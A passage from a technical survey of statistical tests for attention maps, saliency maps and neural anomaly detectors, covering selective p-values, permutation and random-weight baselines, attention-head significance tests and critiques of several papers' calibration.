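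The same scan can have a naive p-value of 0.000 and a selective one of 0.869 when z_obs is large but lies just inside the edge of 𝒵. Suppose z_obs is 10 and the network marks the same region for every z above 9.986. The selective p-value is then about 0.87, because 10 is an ordinary value among those above 9.986. If 𝒵 began at 9.7 instead, the p-value would be about 0.05. Moving the boundary by only 0.3 changes the p-value this much because the bell curve falls so steeply this far from zero.

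For such images the search has to be most accurate near z_obs, which is also where the guess that Lᵢ = 1 applies. In the example with a boundary at 9.986, suppose the score of the pixel that crosses there has a slope of 3. The score is then 0.042 from the threshold at z_obs, and if this pixel is the closest to the threshold, the method adds the interval from 9.958 to 10.042 to 𝒵. Because this interval extends past the true boundary, the p-value falls from 0.87 to about 0.66. The error would not change the conclusion, but it shows that the slope near z_obs is worth checking when the statistic is very large. The assumption of Gaussian noise also matters more for such statistics, since the calculation relies on the exact shape of the curve ten standard deviations from the mean.

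### Time series and EEG

In their 2026 extension, Shiraishi and colleagues test intervals of a time series that receive high attention from a transformer, and apply the test to electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity. They warn that high attention may be an artifact of the model's computation, a particular risk in medical use.

The derivation of the selective p-value also applies to data other than images. If the entries of X are successive sensor readings, the attention region is a set of time points, and the same formula compares the average reading inside the region with the average outside it. Moving along the line raises the readings inside the region and slightly lowers those outside it. The search for 𝒵 works the same way because it needs only the attention scores and their slopes.

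The noise covariance needs more care, because successive readings are rarely independent. The correlation of 0.5^|i−j| from the image simulations is a more natural model for a time series, because points close in the sequence are also close in time. With this correlation, the average of 25 consecutive readings has about 2.8 times the variance it would have if they were independent. Ignoring the correlation would make the test statistic much too large, and conditioning on the selection would not correct for that. In EEG, the brain's background rhythms add correlation over longer periods, so the analyst has to decide whether to treat those rhythms as signal or noise.

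### Selecting before the softmax

Some models use attention in a way that avoids the numerical search. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) tests patches of microscope slides that a network has marked as important for a cancer diagnosis. The slides are so large that pathologists usually label each one as a whole, without marking the cancerous areas. In multiple instance learning, a network learns from such labels by treating each slide as a collection of unlabelled patches.

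The network computes features for each patch and turns them into a raw attention score. A sigmoid maps the score to the range from 0 to 1, a softmax turns the results into weights, and the classifier uses the weighted average of all the patches' features. Hashimoto and colleagues select a patch if its raw score exceeds a fixed threshold. Because the sigmoid and softmax are applied after the raw score is computed, they do not affect the selection, and the exact search for piecewise-linear networks works again.

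The same shortcut does not apply to a vision transformer's attention rollout. The pathology model computes each patch's raw score from that patch's features alone, before any attention step has mixed the patches, whereas a vision transformer's second-layer scores already depend on the first layer's softmax.

Hashimoto and colleagues' test also differs in comparing the marked patch with a similar normal one, because normal tissue varies a great deal. They find the marked patch's k nearest neighbours among normal patches in feature space and choose a representative one. Since the data determine both the marked patch and its reference, the test must condition on both choices. The test controlled the type I error rate on synthetic data and on images based on MNIST handwritten digits, and had more power than an over-conditioned version. They also applied it to real slides.

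Their formula limits the weight any single patch can have. The softmax receives numbers between 0 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest. On a slide with 1,000 patches, no patch can receive more than about 0.27% of the total weight. A patch can therefore stand out on the attention map, and differ significantly from normal tissue, while having little effect on the diagnosis by itself.

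### How the tested models compare with current ones

The "huge" model in the simulations of Shiraishi and colleagues is small by current standards. The vision transformers that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020 had between 86 million and 632 million parameters, so the largest was about 50 times the size of the "huge" model. DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in 2025, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 550 times as many as the "huge" model. The simulated images were also small. Vision transformers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about 12 times as many pixels as the largest simulated images, before counting the three colour channels.

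Some useful transformers are small, though. In *A statistical perspective on transformers for small longitudinal cohort data*, Farhadyar (2026) proposes a deliberately minimal one for studies that follow a few people over a few time points. It starts from a vector autoregressive model, which predicts the current values of several variables from a linear combination of their recent values, and adds only the essential parts of multi-head attention. The test is unlikely to take too long to run on models this small.

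Each check takes more compute in a larger model, roughly in proportion to the compute needed to run the network. The number of checks does not necessarily grow, because it depends on how the attention scores behave along one line. Larger images may even reduce the number of checks, because the scores may change more slowly along that line. When the region covers about a tenth of a 4,096-pixel image with independent noise, raising z by 1 brightens its pixels by only about 0.05 noise standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for a region of 25 pixels out of 256. However, a deeper network can react more sharply to small changes in its input, which would make the guessed Lipschitz constants less reliable.

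Anyone using the test with a larger transformer should therefore first run it on simulated noise images of the right size, with the actual network and the noise covariance of the real data. This takes at least several hundred tests, so whether the method is practical may depend on the running time.

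## Testing attention scores against resampled or random baselines

The selective test in the previous section calculates what chance would produce. An analyst can also simulate chance by repeatedly scrambling or regenerating something, rerunning the model, and counting how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. This works for any architecture and needs no truncation region, but the meaning of the p-value depends on what the analyst changes and what they keep fixed.

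| Baseline | What stays fixed | What changes | What "chance" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structureless image | The network, and the average and spread of each colour channel | All spatial structure | The attention that noise in these colours would get |
| Shuffled pixels | The network and the exact pixel values | The order of the pixels | Every order of the pixels is equally likely |
| Shuffled attention weights | The weights that one attention head gives out | The positions that receive them | The head has no preference among positions |
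| Swapped labels | The network, the inputs and their pairing | Which input in each pair has which label | The two labels are interchangeable |
| Shuffled heads | Two sets of head scores | Which score belongs to which head | The two sets are unrelated |
| Random weights | The architecture and the inputs | Some or all of the learned weights | What a network without that training would produce |

### Attention on structureless images

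Attention scores are almost never exactly zero, so an attention map shows some attention everywhere. Chung and Laletin developed Attention Regularization by the Bootstrap to remove the scores that an image without structure would also receive. (The bootstrap is a statistical method that resamples data with replacement.) Their maps use only the class token's attention weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads. The method has five steps:

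1. Run the network on the image and record its m attention scores.
2. Make a structureless image from resampled or Gaussian pixels.
3. Run the network on this image and record the scores. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times and pool all mB null scores.
4. Convert each observed score aᵢ to zᵢ = (aᵢ − μ̂)/σ̂, where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the pooled null scores.
5. Compute the p-value as the share of null scores that are higher than aᵢ.

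An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Even with calibrated p-values, about 39 of these patches would fall below 0.05 if the image were pure noise. Chung and Laletin therefore also estimate the local false discovery rate, the probability that a score with a particular z comes from noise. Its standard form is

lfdr(z) = π₀f₀(z)/f(z),

where f₀ is the density of the null z-statistics, f is the density of the observed ones, and π₀ is the share of observed scores that come from noise. With π₀ set to 1, the most conservative choice, a z-value that is four times as common in the image as in the null scores has a local false discovery rate of 0.25.

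To clean the map, the method sets every score with z ≤ 0 to zero, then does the same to every score whose p-value or local false discovery rate exceeds a chosen threshold. A third version estimates π₀, the share of scores that are null, and removes that share, starting with the lowest scores.

Pooling the null scores assumes that noise attracts the same attention everywhere in the image. Suppose a network always gives its corner patches enough attention to put them in the top 5% of the pool. The error rate over all patches would still be 5%, but the corners would be significant in every noise image. Comparing each patch only with null scores from the same position avoids this, but it takes at least 19 structureless images to reach a p-value of 0.05, and Chung and Laletin generally use one.

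Their noise removal also became weaker as B, the number of structureless images, increased, which they attribute to p-values moving towards zero. This suggests a problem, because a p-value calculated as a share of null scores should become more stable as B increases, without drifting in one direction. The printed formula for the p-value adds an observed z-statistic to a null one, where only the null one belongs. If the plus sign means that the code pools the two sets of scores, observed scores make up half the pool when B is 1 and only an eleventh when B is 10, which could explain the drift. Anyone implementing the test should compare each score with null scores alone.

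### Noise squares in photographs

Chung and Laletin tested the method by inserting a 100 by 100 pixel square of Gaussian noise into photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The network was a DINO vision transformer, originally trained without labels. Their main measure, the suppression factor D, is the average percentile rank of the square's scores within the map after cleaning, divided by the average before cleaning. A value of 0 means the noise is gone, and 1 means no improvement.

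Over 1,286 images, D was 0.057 with p-value thresholds, 0.069 with local false discovery rates and 0.081 with the estimated π₀. Resampled pixels and Gaussian pixels gave the same results within the margin of error. The method removes most of the attention on these squares.

But the 1,286 images include only those whose noise square had an average z between −1 and 1. Chung and Laletin left out the others because the network sometimes treats an inserted square as a meaningful object. The excluded images are the most likely to produce false positives in a test of the null hypothesis that a patch is noise. If the z-statistics of noise were standard normal, 5% would exceed 1.645. Discarding every value above 1 would remove all of these, so a test at the 0.05 level would appear to have no false positives. The filter applies to the average over a square, so single patches can still exceed 1, but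 it still makes false positives look rarer than they are. Without the filter, suppression was still good on average, although some squares kept high scores.

Even on unfiltered images, D does not measure the type I error rate. Chung and Laletin use a p-value threshold of 0.3 for their main results and call it rather arbitrary. At that threshold, calibrated p-values would leave about 30% of noise patches in the map. D improves when a method removes those patches too, and a method that erased the whole map would score a perfect 0. Chung and Laletin's "sensitivity" is the share of attention that the method removes from the noise square, and their "specificity" is the share that it keeps elsewhere, in plain background as well as objects. Together these show the trade-off between removing noise and losing detail, but they do not measure how often noise crosses a significance threshold.

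In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a dog with a square of noise added, the p-values are far from uniform. If they were uniform, 10% would fall below 0.10, but the lowest 10% in this square extend up to 0.42. This is probably because the class token's attention weights add up to one, so attention to the dog leaves less for the noise than it would get in an image full of noise. Across all the paper's images, the p-values shifted towards zero as the squares attracted more attention. The test can therefore be conservative for some photographs and liberal for others. Using fresh noise images as the originals would check the type I error rate directly, because the null hypothesis would then be true by construction.

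The method suppressed noise a few times less effectively when the noise was scattered in small clusters. Clusters that fell on an object often received high attention, probably because a patch's vector in the last layer also contains information from its surroundings. A significant score therefore does not show that the pixels at that spot are informative. Drawing the null pixels from a wider distribution made the method attribute more scores to noise. With DINOv2, a later model with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, most noise squares received little attention even before cleaning, and the method reduced that attention further without filtering the images.

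Chung and Laletin also cleaned the maps of 150 lung scans, 50 each from malignant, benign and normal cases. They set the thresholds at the median p-value and median local false discovery rate, which removes about half the scores whatever the scan shows. The cleaned maps therefore had fewer non-zero scores, but this does not show that they were more accurate.

### When shuffling pixels gives a valid test

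Drawing the pixels without replacement turns the bootstrap into a permutation test, which is exact provided that the pixels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. The original image's test statistic is then equally likely to take any rank among the statistics of the shuffled images. With B random shuffles, the p-value is (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as extreme)/(B + 1), the same form as in the randomization test of Burns and colleagues.

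The test also corrects for selection if the analyst runs every shuffled image through the network to select a new region. If the analyst shuffled the pixels but kept the original region, the test would compare a region that the network selected with regions it did not select.

In their 2024 simulations, Shiraishi and colleagues ran the network on 1,000 shuffled versions of each image, but their permutation test failed to control the type I error rate. They do not attribute the failure to independent or correlated noise.

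Theory suggests that the correlated noise causes the test to fail. With independent noise and the same true brightness everywhere, the pixels are exchangeable and the test should work. Shiraishi and colleagues didn't add one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value formula, but with 1,000 shuffles this raises the error rate at the 0.05 level only from 5.0% to 5.1%. A clear failure with independent noise would therefore suggest a mistake in the code.

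When noise is correlated, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, and shuffling separates them. In a 16 by 16 image with the correlation used in the simulations (0.5 between neighbours in a row), the contrast between a 5 by 5 region fixed in advance and the rest of the image has a standard deviation of about 0.31 before shuffling but only 0.21 after. The permutation test therefore underestimates how much the contrast varies by chance, and at the 0.05 level it rejects a true null hypothesis about 18% of the time. Because the region is fixed in advance, this error does not come from selection by the network, so running the network on every shuffled image cannot correct it.

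Real images also violate exchangeability because their true brightness varies by location. Duy and colleagues' permutation test on brain scans has the same problem, as described above.

If the noise covariance is known, the analyst can replace shuffling with fresh noise images that have that covariance and the same average brightness. For any network, this gives a valid test of the hypothesis that the true image is flat. It still does not test for equal averages in an image with structure, as the selective test does.

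### What attention heads do

Researchers who study language models usually ask about an attention head's behaviour over many texts, so they have the repeated observations that a single scan lacks. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model. For each role a head might play, they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens (words or parts of words) that a head in that role should attend to. For a local head, for example, the sieve is the current token and the two on either side. The head's score is

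β = (average attention to tokens in the sieve)/(average attention to all tokens).

A head that spreads its attention evenly has a β score of 1. Pande and colleagues used a one-sided z-test on 1,000 inputs from each of four language tasks to test the null hypothesis that a head's mean β over all possible inputs is at most 3. The test matters because a few extreme inputs can push a head's sample average above 3 without giving good evidence that its true mean is that high.

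On average, 73% of heads qualified as delimiter heads, which attend to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of sentences. About 71% of the syntactic heads, which attend to grammatically related words, were also local heads, which attend to nearby words. Because related words tend to be close together, a head will often pass a test for grammar just by attending to nearby words.

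Pande and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 partly because the average score in the same data was about 2.8, so their hypothesis depended partly on the data used to test it. This probably had little effect on the error rate, since only 1.8% of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95. A bigger puzzle is how they found many block heads, which attend to tokens in the same sentence. In a two-sentence input, a head that gives all its attention to the current token's sentence has an average β of about 2 by the printed formula, whatever the sentence lengths, so it could not pass the threshold. The code may count the empty tokens that pad short inputs, so anyone reusing the threshold should check how the code measures length.

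Later studies more often build the null distribution by shuffling. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests whether a head attends especially to a prefix at the start of the prompt by shuffling the attention weights that one token gives to earlier positions. The shuffle excludes the token's attention to itself and to the first token, which attracts attention regardless of its content. The remaining positions still need to be exchangeable, and they aren't if the head gives more weight to recent tokens. The test would then tend to miss attention to the prefix.

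Testing every head creates a multiple-testing problem. Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 208 heads, so about 10 would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) therefore uses a maximum-statistic test. Each pair of prompts gives every head a score, which is equally likely to be positive or negative under the null hypothesis. The researchers flipped the signs at random 5,000 times, recorded the highest average among all heads each time, and called a head significant only if its real average exceeded 95% of these maxima. This keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%. For 208 independent heads with standard normal scores, the cut-off would rise from 1.64 to about 3.5. The test found 29 significant heads across two rules that the model had to learn from ten examples. A similar test for attention maps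 would compare the highest patch score with the highest score in each null image, not with the pool of all null scores.

Resampling does not help if it leaves out the step that chose the heads. In *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), four of the 144 heads in the language model GPT-2 small stood out for attending to repeated words. None of 10,000 random groups of four heads had as high an average on the same measure. If the researchers picked the four highest-scoring heads, this result was almost certain even if all the scores were noise, because 10,000 draws from about 17 million possible groups would almost never include the top one. The paper's other controls were more informative, showing that one of the four heads attends to all earlier text, whether or not it contains repeated words.

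*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses matched pairs of inputs labelled high and low, and its null hypothesis is that the labels within each pair are exchangeable. Each trial reassigns the labels and reruns the entire search, from a shortlist of 192 heads to a pool of 48 and then the final set. The researchers run the test only when the selection and evaluation data each contain at least eight separate pairs. They caution that rejecting the null hypothesis does not prove that the chosen heads are the only mechanism.

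Researchers' choices can also be part of the selection. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), the four attention heads whose removal most affected a language model were all among the 38, out of 192, with the highest text-copying scores. Shuffling the scores among the heads gave a p-value of 0.0013. Also choosing the best of three kinds of score and three cut-offs in each shuffle raised the p-value about tenfold, to 0.0133, though the result was still statistically significant.

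The shuffle should also preserve patterns that would exist without the effect being tested. Important heads may cluster in certain layers for any task, which would make two tasks appear to share a specific mechanism. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore shuffles heads only within their own layer. In one model with 208 heads, 13 of the 15 most important heads for one task were also among the top 15 for the other, compared with about one expected by chance. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested, with p-values below 0.0001, so clustering by layer cannot explain it.

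### Networks with random weights

A map can also look meaningful because of the image and the architecture, regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down. If the map barely changes, it cannot explain what the network learned.

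Simple gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, changed substantially, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a method related to CAM from an earlier section. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper maps by discarding negative gradients, hardly changed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. For some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomized many layers, although the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched those in the original map.

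In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues kept the images and the architecture but trained a new network on shuffled labels. The new network had to memorize the labels because they were no longer connected to the images. If a map looks the same for this network and one trained on the correct labels, it cannot show how the images relate to their correct labels.

Both checks measure the similarity between maps and produce no p-values. Their results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) introduced tasks with several objects per image, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed the check on these tasks. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore still distinguish trained from random networks on another.

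The evidence for vision transformers is more limited. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reported that its attention maps broke down as the researchers randomized more layers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) likewise found that random weights generally changed the maps of pretrained vision transformers a lot. But across the architectures in that study, most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when the researchers shuffled the pixels. A test against shuffled images would have little power for such maps, because the null scores would be similar to the observed ones.

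*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random-weight check into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The test applies the same interpretability analysis to the trained network and to B networks with random weights, then computes the p-value with the formula used above for shuffled images. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

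Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's internal values. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomly initialized copies of BERT. A random network still preserves information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

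The meaning of a rejection depends on which weights the analyst randomizes. In a third experiment, the researchers used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names. They randomized the transformer layers but kept the learned word vectors that enter the first layer. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than this baseline, which is evidence that they add geographical information. Beating random guessing would not show this, because the word vectors alone already do that.

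## Testing anomalies flagged by autoencoders, nearest neighbours and one-class networks

The selective test examines only the inputs, or regions of an input, that the anomaly detector has already flagged. It can therefore remove flags, but it cannot find anomalies that the detector missed.

### Two thresholds in a row

Suppose a detector flags 5% of normal inputs, and a calibrated test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis for 5% of those. The share of normal inputs that end up significant is

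0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

The selective test guarantees only the rate among flagged inputs. How many inputs get flagged depends on where the analyst set the detector's threshold.

Anomalies have to pass both thresholds too. In a made-up example, the anomaly score is standard normal for normal inputs and has a mean of 3 for anomalies, and the detector flags scores above 1.645. A test that used the score as its statistic would reject above 2.81, which 0.25% of normal inputs exceed. The table gives the expected outcome for 10,000 inputs, 100 of them anomalies.

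| | Normal inputs | Anomalies | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 495 | 91 | 16% |
| Significant in the test | 25 | 58 | 70% |

The test removes 95% of the false alarms but raises the number of missed anomalies from 9 to 42. Raising the detector's threshold to 2.81 would have had exactly the same effect without any test. At a given rate of false alarms, a selective test can find more anomalies than a stricter threshold only if its statistic contains information that the score lacks. The choice of statistic therefore matters as much as the correction for selection.

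An analyst who wants fewer misses can lower the detector's threshold and rely more on the test to screen out false alarms. If the detector flagged 20% of normal inputs, 1% of normal inputs would test as significant, and the number of anomalies found would rise from 58 to 75.

With detectors that mark a region, nearly every image has some pixels above the threshold and is therefore tested. Among images for which the null hypothesis is true, the final error rate is then close to 5%, rather than 0.25%.

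### Pixels that an autoencoder rebuilds badly

Miwa and colleagues call their test for variational autoencoders the VAE-AD Test. During training, the encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a random draw with that mean and variance. When testing, Miwa and colleagues skip the draw and decode the mean, so the same image always gives the same reconstruction and the same region.

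Along the line X(z), the difference between pixel i and its rebuilt value is αᵢ + βᵢz on each linear piece. The anomaly score is the absolute value of this difference, so with a threshold of λ the pixel belongs to the region when

αᵢ + βᵢz ≥ λ or αᵢ + βᵢz ≤ −λ.

For example, if the difference is 0.5 + 0.5z and λ is 1.5, the pixel is in the region when z is at least 2 or at most −4. As z falls below 2, the pixel leaves the region, and it returns at −4, now darker than its reconstruction instead of brighter. This is one way the truncation region 𝒵 can have several pieces.

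The search along the line is the same as for piecewise-linear networks. However, the paper's theorem swaps the upper and lower limits in its formula for the interval ends, so the signs need checking by anyone implementing it. An inequality βz ≤ α gives an upper limit on z when β is positive and a lower limit when β is negative.

The absolute value also creates a mismatch between the detector and the test. Pixels that are brighter than their reconstruction and pixels that are darker both get high scores, but they can cancel out in the test's average, as in the earlier example of a lesion with a bright rim and a dark core. Weighting each pixel by the sign of its error would avoid this, but the test would then also have to condition on those signs, which can greatly reduce its power, as the tests for one-class networks show.

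The evidence for calibration includes the si4onnx check described earlier, in which a VAE gave uniform selective p-values on 500 noise images.

### Rebuilding an image in many steps

Diffusion models usually rebuild images in more detail than autoencoders. In *Statistical Test for Diffusion-Based Anomaly Localization via Selective Inference*, Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model on normal images only, so that it learns to remove noise from them. To examine a new image, they add noise up to an intermediate step and let the model remove it step by step. The result keeps the large features of the original but tends to lose details unlike anything in the training images. Adding more noise erases more of an anomaly, but also more of what is particular to the patient or product.

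The anomaly score is the absolute difference between the original and the rebuilt image, after a filter has averaged the difference over neighbouring pixels. The region consists of the pixels whose score is at least λ.

The model runs its network again at every denoising step, so the selection depends on a long chain of network outputs. Let xₜ be the noisy image at step t, cₜ the share of its variance that comes from the original image, and eₜ the network's estimate of the noise. In the version without fresh randomness, one step first estimates the clean image,

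f = (xₜ − √(1 − cₜ) eₜ)/√cₜ,

and then adds back a smaller amount of the estimated noise:

xₜ₋₁ = √cₜ₋₁ f + √(1 − cₜ₋₁) eₜ.

Both formulas only add and multiply by constants. If the network is piecewise linear, the whole step is too. Suppose that on the current piece a pixel of xₜ is 1 + 0.5z and its estimated noise is 0.2 + 0.1z, with cₜ = 0.64 and cₜ₋₁ = 0.9216. Then

f = (1 + 0.5z − 0.6(0.2 + 0.1z))/0.8 = 1.1 + 0.55z

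xₜ₋₁ = 0.96(1.1 + 0.55z) + 0.28(0.2 + 0.1z) = 1.112 + 0.556z.

The new value is again a constant plus a multiple of z, so the search can pass it to the next step and add that step's inequalities to the list. Fifty denoising steps amount to one network fifty times as deep, so each run takes longer and the line breaks into more and shorter pieces. Stopping after one piece therefore causes an especially large loss of power. The exact method does not cover the many diffusion models whose networks contain self-attention.

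The model starts by adding random noise, so the search has to use the same noise draws at every z. Fixing the draws leaves the test valid because they are independent of the image. However, the model could mark a different region with different draws, and rerunning it until the region looks convincing would be another selection.

Katsuoka and colleagues compare the region's average brightness with the average over the same pixels in a randomly chosen normal image. For 25 pixels with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the difference has a standard deviation of √(2/25), or 0.28. Using the other 231 pixels of the same image instead would give 0.21. As with the saliency-map test, using a second image avoids the problem of ordinary contrast within an image only if the two images are aligned and have the same normal brightness in that area. Katsuoka and colleagues report that the test controls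 false positives in medical and industrial applications.

### Distance to the nearest normal examples

The nearest-neighbour test has two versions. Niihori and colleagues' preprint of February 2025, which named the test Stat-kNNAD, compares the input with the average of its k nearest normal examples. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference*, which Niihori, Nishino and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later that year, compares it with the medoid, the neighbour with the smallest total distance to the others. Thanh and colleagues describe the null hypothesis as equality with the k-th nearest neighbour, which fits both versions only when k is 1.

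Both versions treat the normal examples as noisy too, so a different draw of the noise could have produced different neighbours. The test has to hold the whole choice fixed:

| What must stay the same | Condition on z |
|---|---|
| Which examples are the k nearest, and which of them is the k-th | Each squared distance stays on the same side of the k-th |
| The score exceeds the threshold θ | The squared distance to the k-th neighbour is at least k^(2/d) × exp(2θ), where d is the number of features |
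| The chosen k gives the highest score | The squared distance is at least a fixed multiple of the one for every other candidate k |
| The sign of each feature's difference (preprint only) | One linear inequality per feature |
| Which neighbour is the medoid (NeurIPS version only) | Its total distance to the other neighbours stays the smallest |

On a linear piece of the network, the features are linear in z and the squared distances are quadratic, so the ends of most of these ranges come from solving quadratic equations. The medoid condition is also quadratic with three neighbours, because it reduces to comparing single distances. With five or ten neighbours, it involves comparing sums of several distances, each a square root, and needs numerical root-finding, although the paper describes all the conditions as linear or quadratic. With two neighbours, the totals always tie, so the analyst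 needs a fixed rule for breaking ties.

Only the input and the neighbours used in the statistic change along the line. With k = 1 and 100 normal examples, the network has to process two changing images, while the features of the other 99 examples stay fixed.

Choosing k from the data means computing the score for several values of k, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, and keeping the highest score. The extra condition in the table corrects the p-value for this choice, but the detector will still flag more normal inputs than planned if the analyst set θ from scores with a single k.

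In simulations with 1,000 trials per setting and between 100 and 1,000 normal examples, both versions kept the type I error rate near or below 5%, but the naive test did not. The Bonferroni correction was so conservative that its error rate was almost zero, as was its power on real tabular and image data. With k = 10 and 100 examples, it multiplies the p-value by about 17 trillion, the number of ways to choose 10 neighbours from 100 examples.

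The NeurIPS version also compares against Hotelling's T² test, a classical method that assumes all normal data come from a single Gaussian distribution. Hotelling's test and the selective test both had more power than the other methods when this assumption held, but Hotelling's test no longer controlled the error rate when the normal data formed several clusters. The nearest-neighbour test is therefore most useful for varied normal data. But this variety also makes its null hypothesis doubtful, because a new normal input's true signal may differ slightly from that of every example.

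### Selected by features, tested by pixels

For images, Niihori and colleagues used MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of industrial products and materials with and without defects. They cut photographs about 900 to 1,000 pixels wide into patches of 30 by 30 pixels and compared each patch with 100 normal patches from the same position. They measured the distances between patches using the internal features of a ResNet, a convolutional network trained to classify everyday photographs.

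The preprint used k = 1 for these experiments and tested the difference in average pixel value between the patch and its neighbour. This statistic measures only brightness, while the network can also respond to texture and shape. A scratch with a bright edge and a dark groove may get a high anomaly score from the network but leave the average unchanged. The test would then fail to confirm a correct alarm about 95% of the time.

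The NeurIPS version used k = 3 and replaced the average with the distance between the pixels of the patch and those of the medoid:

T = ‖X_test − X_medoid‖/√2.

For independent noise of standard deviation 1, T follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is now the number of pixels. (One theorem in the paper gives (1 + n)d degrees of freedom, where n is the number of normal examples, but the proof correctly uses d.) The next table shows how far each of three made-up defects in a 900-pixel patch moves the average difference and the squared distance T², in null standard deviations and before any correction for selection.

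| Defect | Average pixel value | Squared pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pixels darker by 3 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Scratch with 20 pixels brighter by 3 and 20 darker by 3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Whole patch brighter by 0.15 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The distance is clearly better for scratches and worse for a faint change over the whole patch. Neither statistic measures distance in the feature space where the detector flagged the patch as unusual, so a large p-value does not mean that the unusual features came from noise.

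The mismatch also affects the correction. If the network were insensitive to overall brightness, moving along the preprint's line would hardly change the selection, and the selective p-value would be close to the naive one. In the published examples, the two were not close. One normal patch had a naive p-value of 0.040 and a selective one of 0.640, so the selection did depend on brightness.

Using the pixel distance requires a stronger assumption about the noise. The preprint allowed any known covariance, but the NeurIPS version assumes independent noise with equal variance across pixels. If neighbouring pixels share so much noise that 900 pixels vary like only 90 independent ones, this test would reject a true null hypothesis about 29% of the time at the 0.05 level, even with a reference chosen in advance.

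Niihori and colleagues report an error rate below 5% on the ten categories they tested, out of 15 in the collection. They chose these ten because the data seemed to follow a normal distribution, so the result may not extend to the other five. The NeurIPS version illustrates one normal patch from each of the ten categories, and their selective p-values all lie between 0.056 and 0.277. Ten draws from a uniform distribution would almost never all fall below 0.28. This does not prove that the test is miscalibrated, because the illustrated patches all have naive p-values below 0.05, which makes low selective p-values more likely. But it is a good reason to plot the full distribution of p-values for normal patches.

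### One-class networks

The Deep SVDD test of Thanh and colleagues, called PADI, has a simpler selection event. The detector flags an input when its squared distance from the centre is at least τ, and the test has to preserve only that yes-or-no decision. On each linear piece, the network's output minus the centre is u₀ + u₁z, where u₀ and u₁ are lists of numbers, so the condition is the quadratic inequality

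‖u₁‖²z² + 2(u₀·u₁)z + ‖u₀‖² ≥ τ.

If the network has two outputs and u₀ + u₁z = (0.6z − 1, 0.8z), the score is z² − 1.2z + 1. With τ = 2.6, the detector flags the input when z is at most −0.8 or at least 2. The test statistic is a sum of absolute differences and cannot be negative, so only values of at least 2 matter. If this linear piece covers z from 1 to 3, it adds the interval [2, 3] to 𝒵.

Thanh and colleagues set τ at the 95th percentile of the scores of the normal training data. Training pulls these same examples towards the centre, so new normal inputs may score higher, and the detector may flag more than 5% of them. The selective p-value remains valid because τ is fixed before the test, but the overall figure of 0.25% could be too low.

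They first tested the method on simulated data with five features, running each setting 1,000 times. The type I error rate stayed near 5% for independent and slightly correlated noise. It also did so for three non-Gaussian distributions, and for as many as 80 features. Two ablations, versions of the method with one condition removed, both failed to control the error rate:

- Without the condition on the signs, the test treats a sum of absolute values as a Gaussian number centred at zero. For five independent features, this mistake alone would lead an otherwise ordinary test to reject about 36% of pure-noise inputs, even if no detector had selected them.
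- Without the condition that the detector flagged the input, the error rate was higher still.

The second result is the better evidence that selection by the detector causes harm. A naive test that uses the Gaussian formula for this statistic also has the sign mistake, so its high error rate overstates the effect of selection.

The real data included five tables with 8 to 31 features, on breast cancer, Parkinson's disease, pharmacy medicines, credit card fraud and pulsars. For images, Thanh and colleagues used five MVTec AD categories (carpet, grid, tile, wood and zipper), shrank each photograph to a 300 by 300 pixel greyscale image, and cut it into 100 patches of 30 by 30. The error rate was close to 5% on all ten datasets, and PADI had more power than the version that conditions on a single linear piece. The paper shows the rates only as plots. It reports the same pattern for Deep SAD,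 a variant of the detector that also learns from a few labelled anomalies.

In their image experiments, which they describe as a proof of concept, Thanh and colleagues counted a patch as anomalous if at least 45 of its 900 pixels (5%) belonged to a defect. A patch with 44 defective pixels therefore counted as normal, and rejecting its null hypothesis counted as a false positive even though that hypothesis was false.

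With 100 independent patches per photograph, a false positive rate of 0.25% per patch would give about 22% of defect-free photographs at least one significant patch. The next section covers corrections for testing many patches at once.

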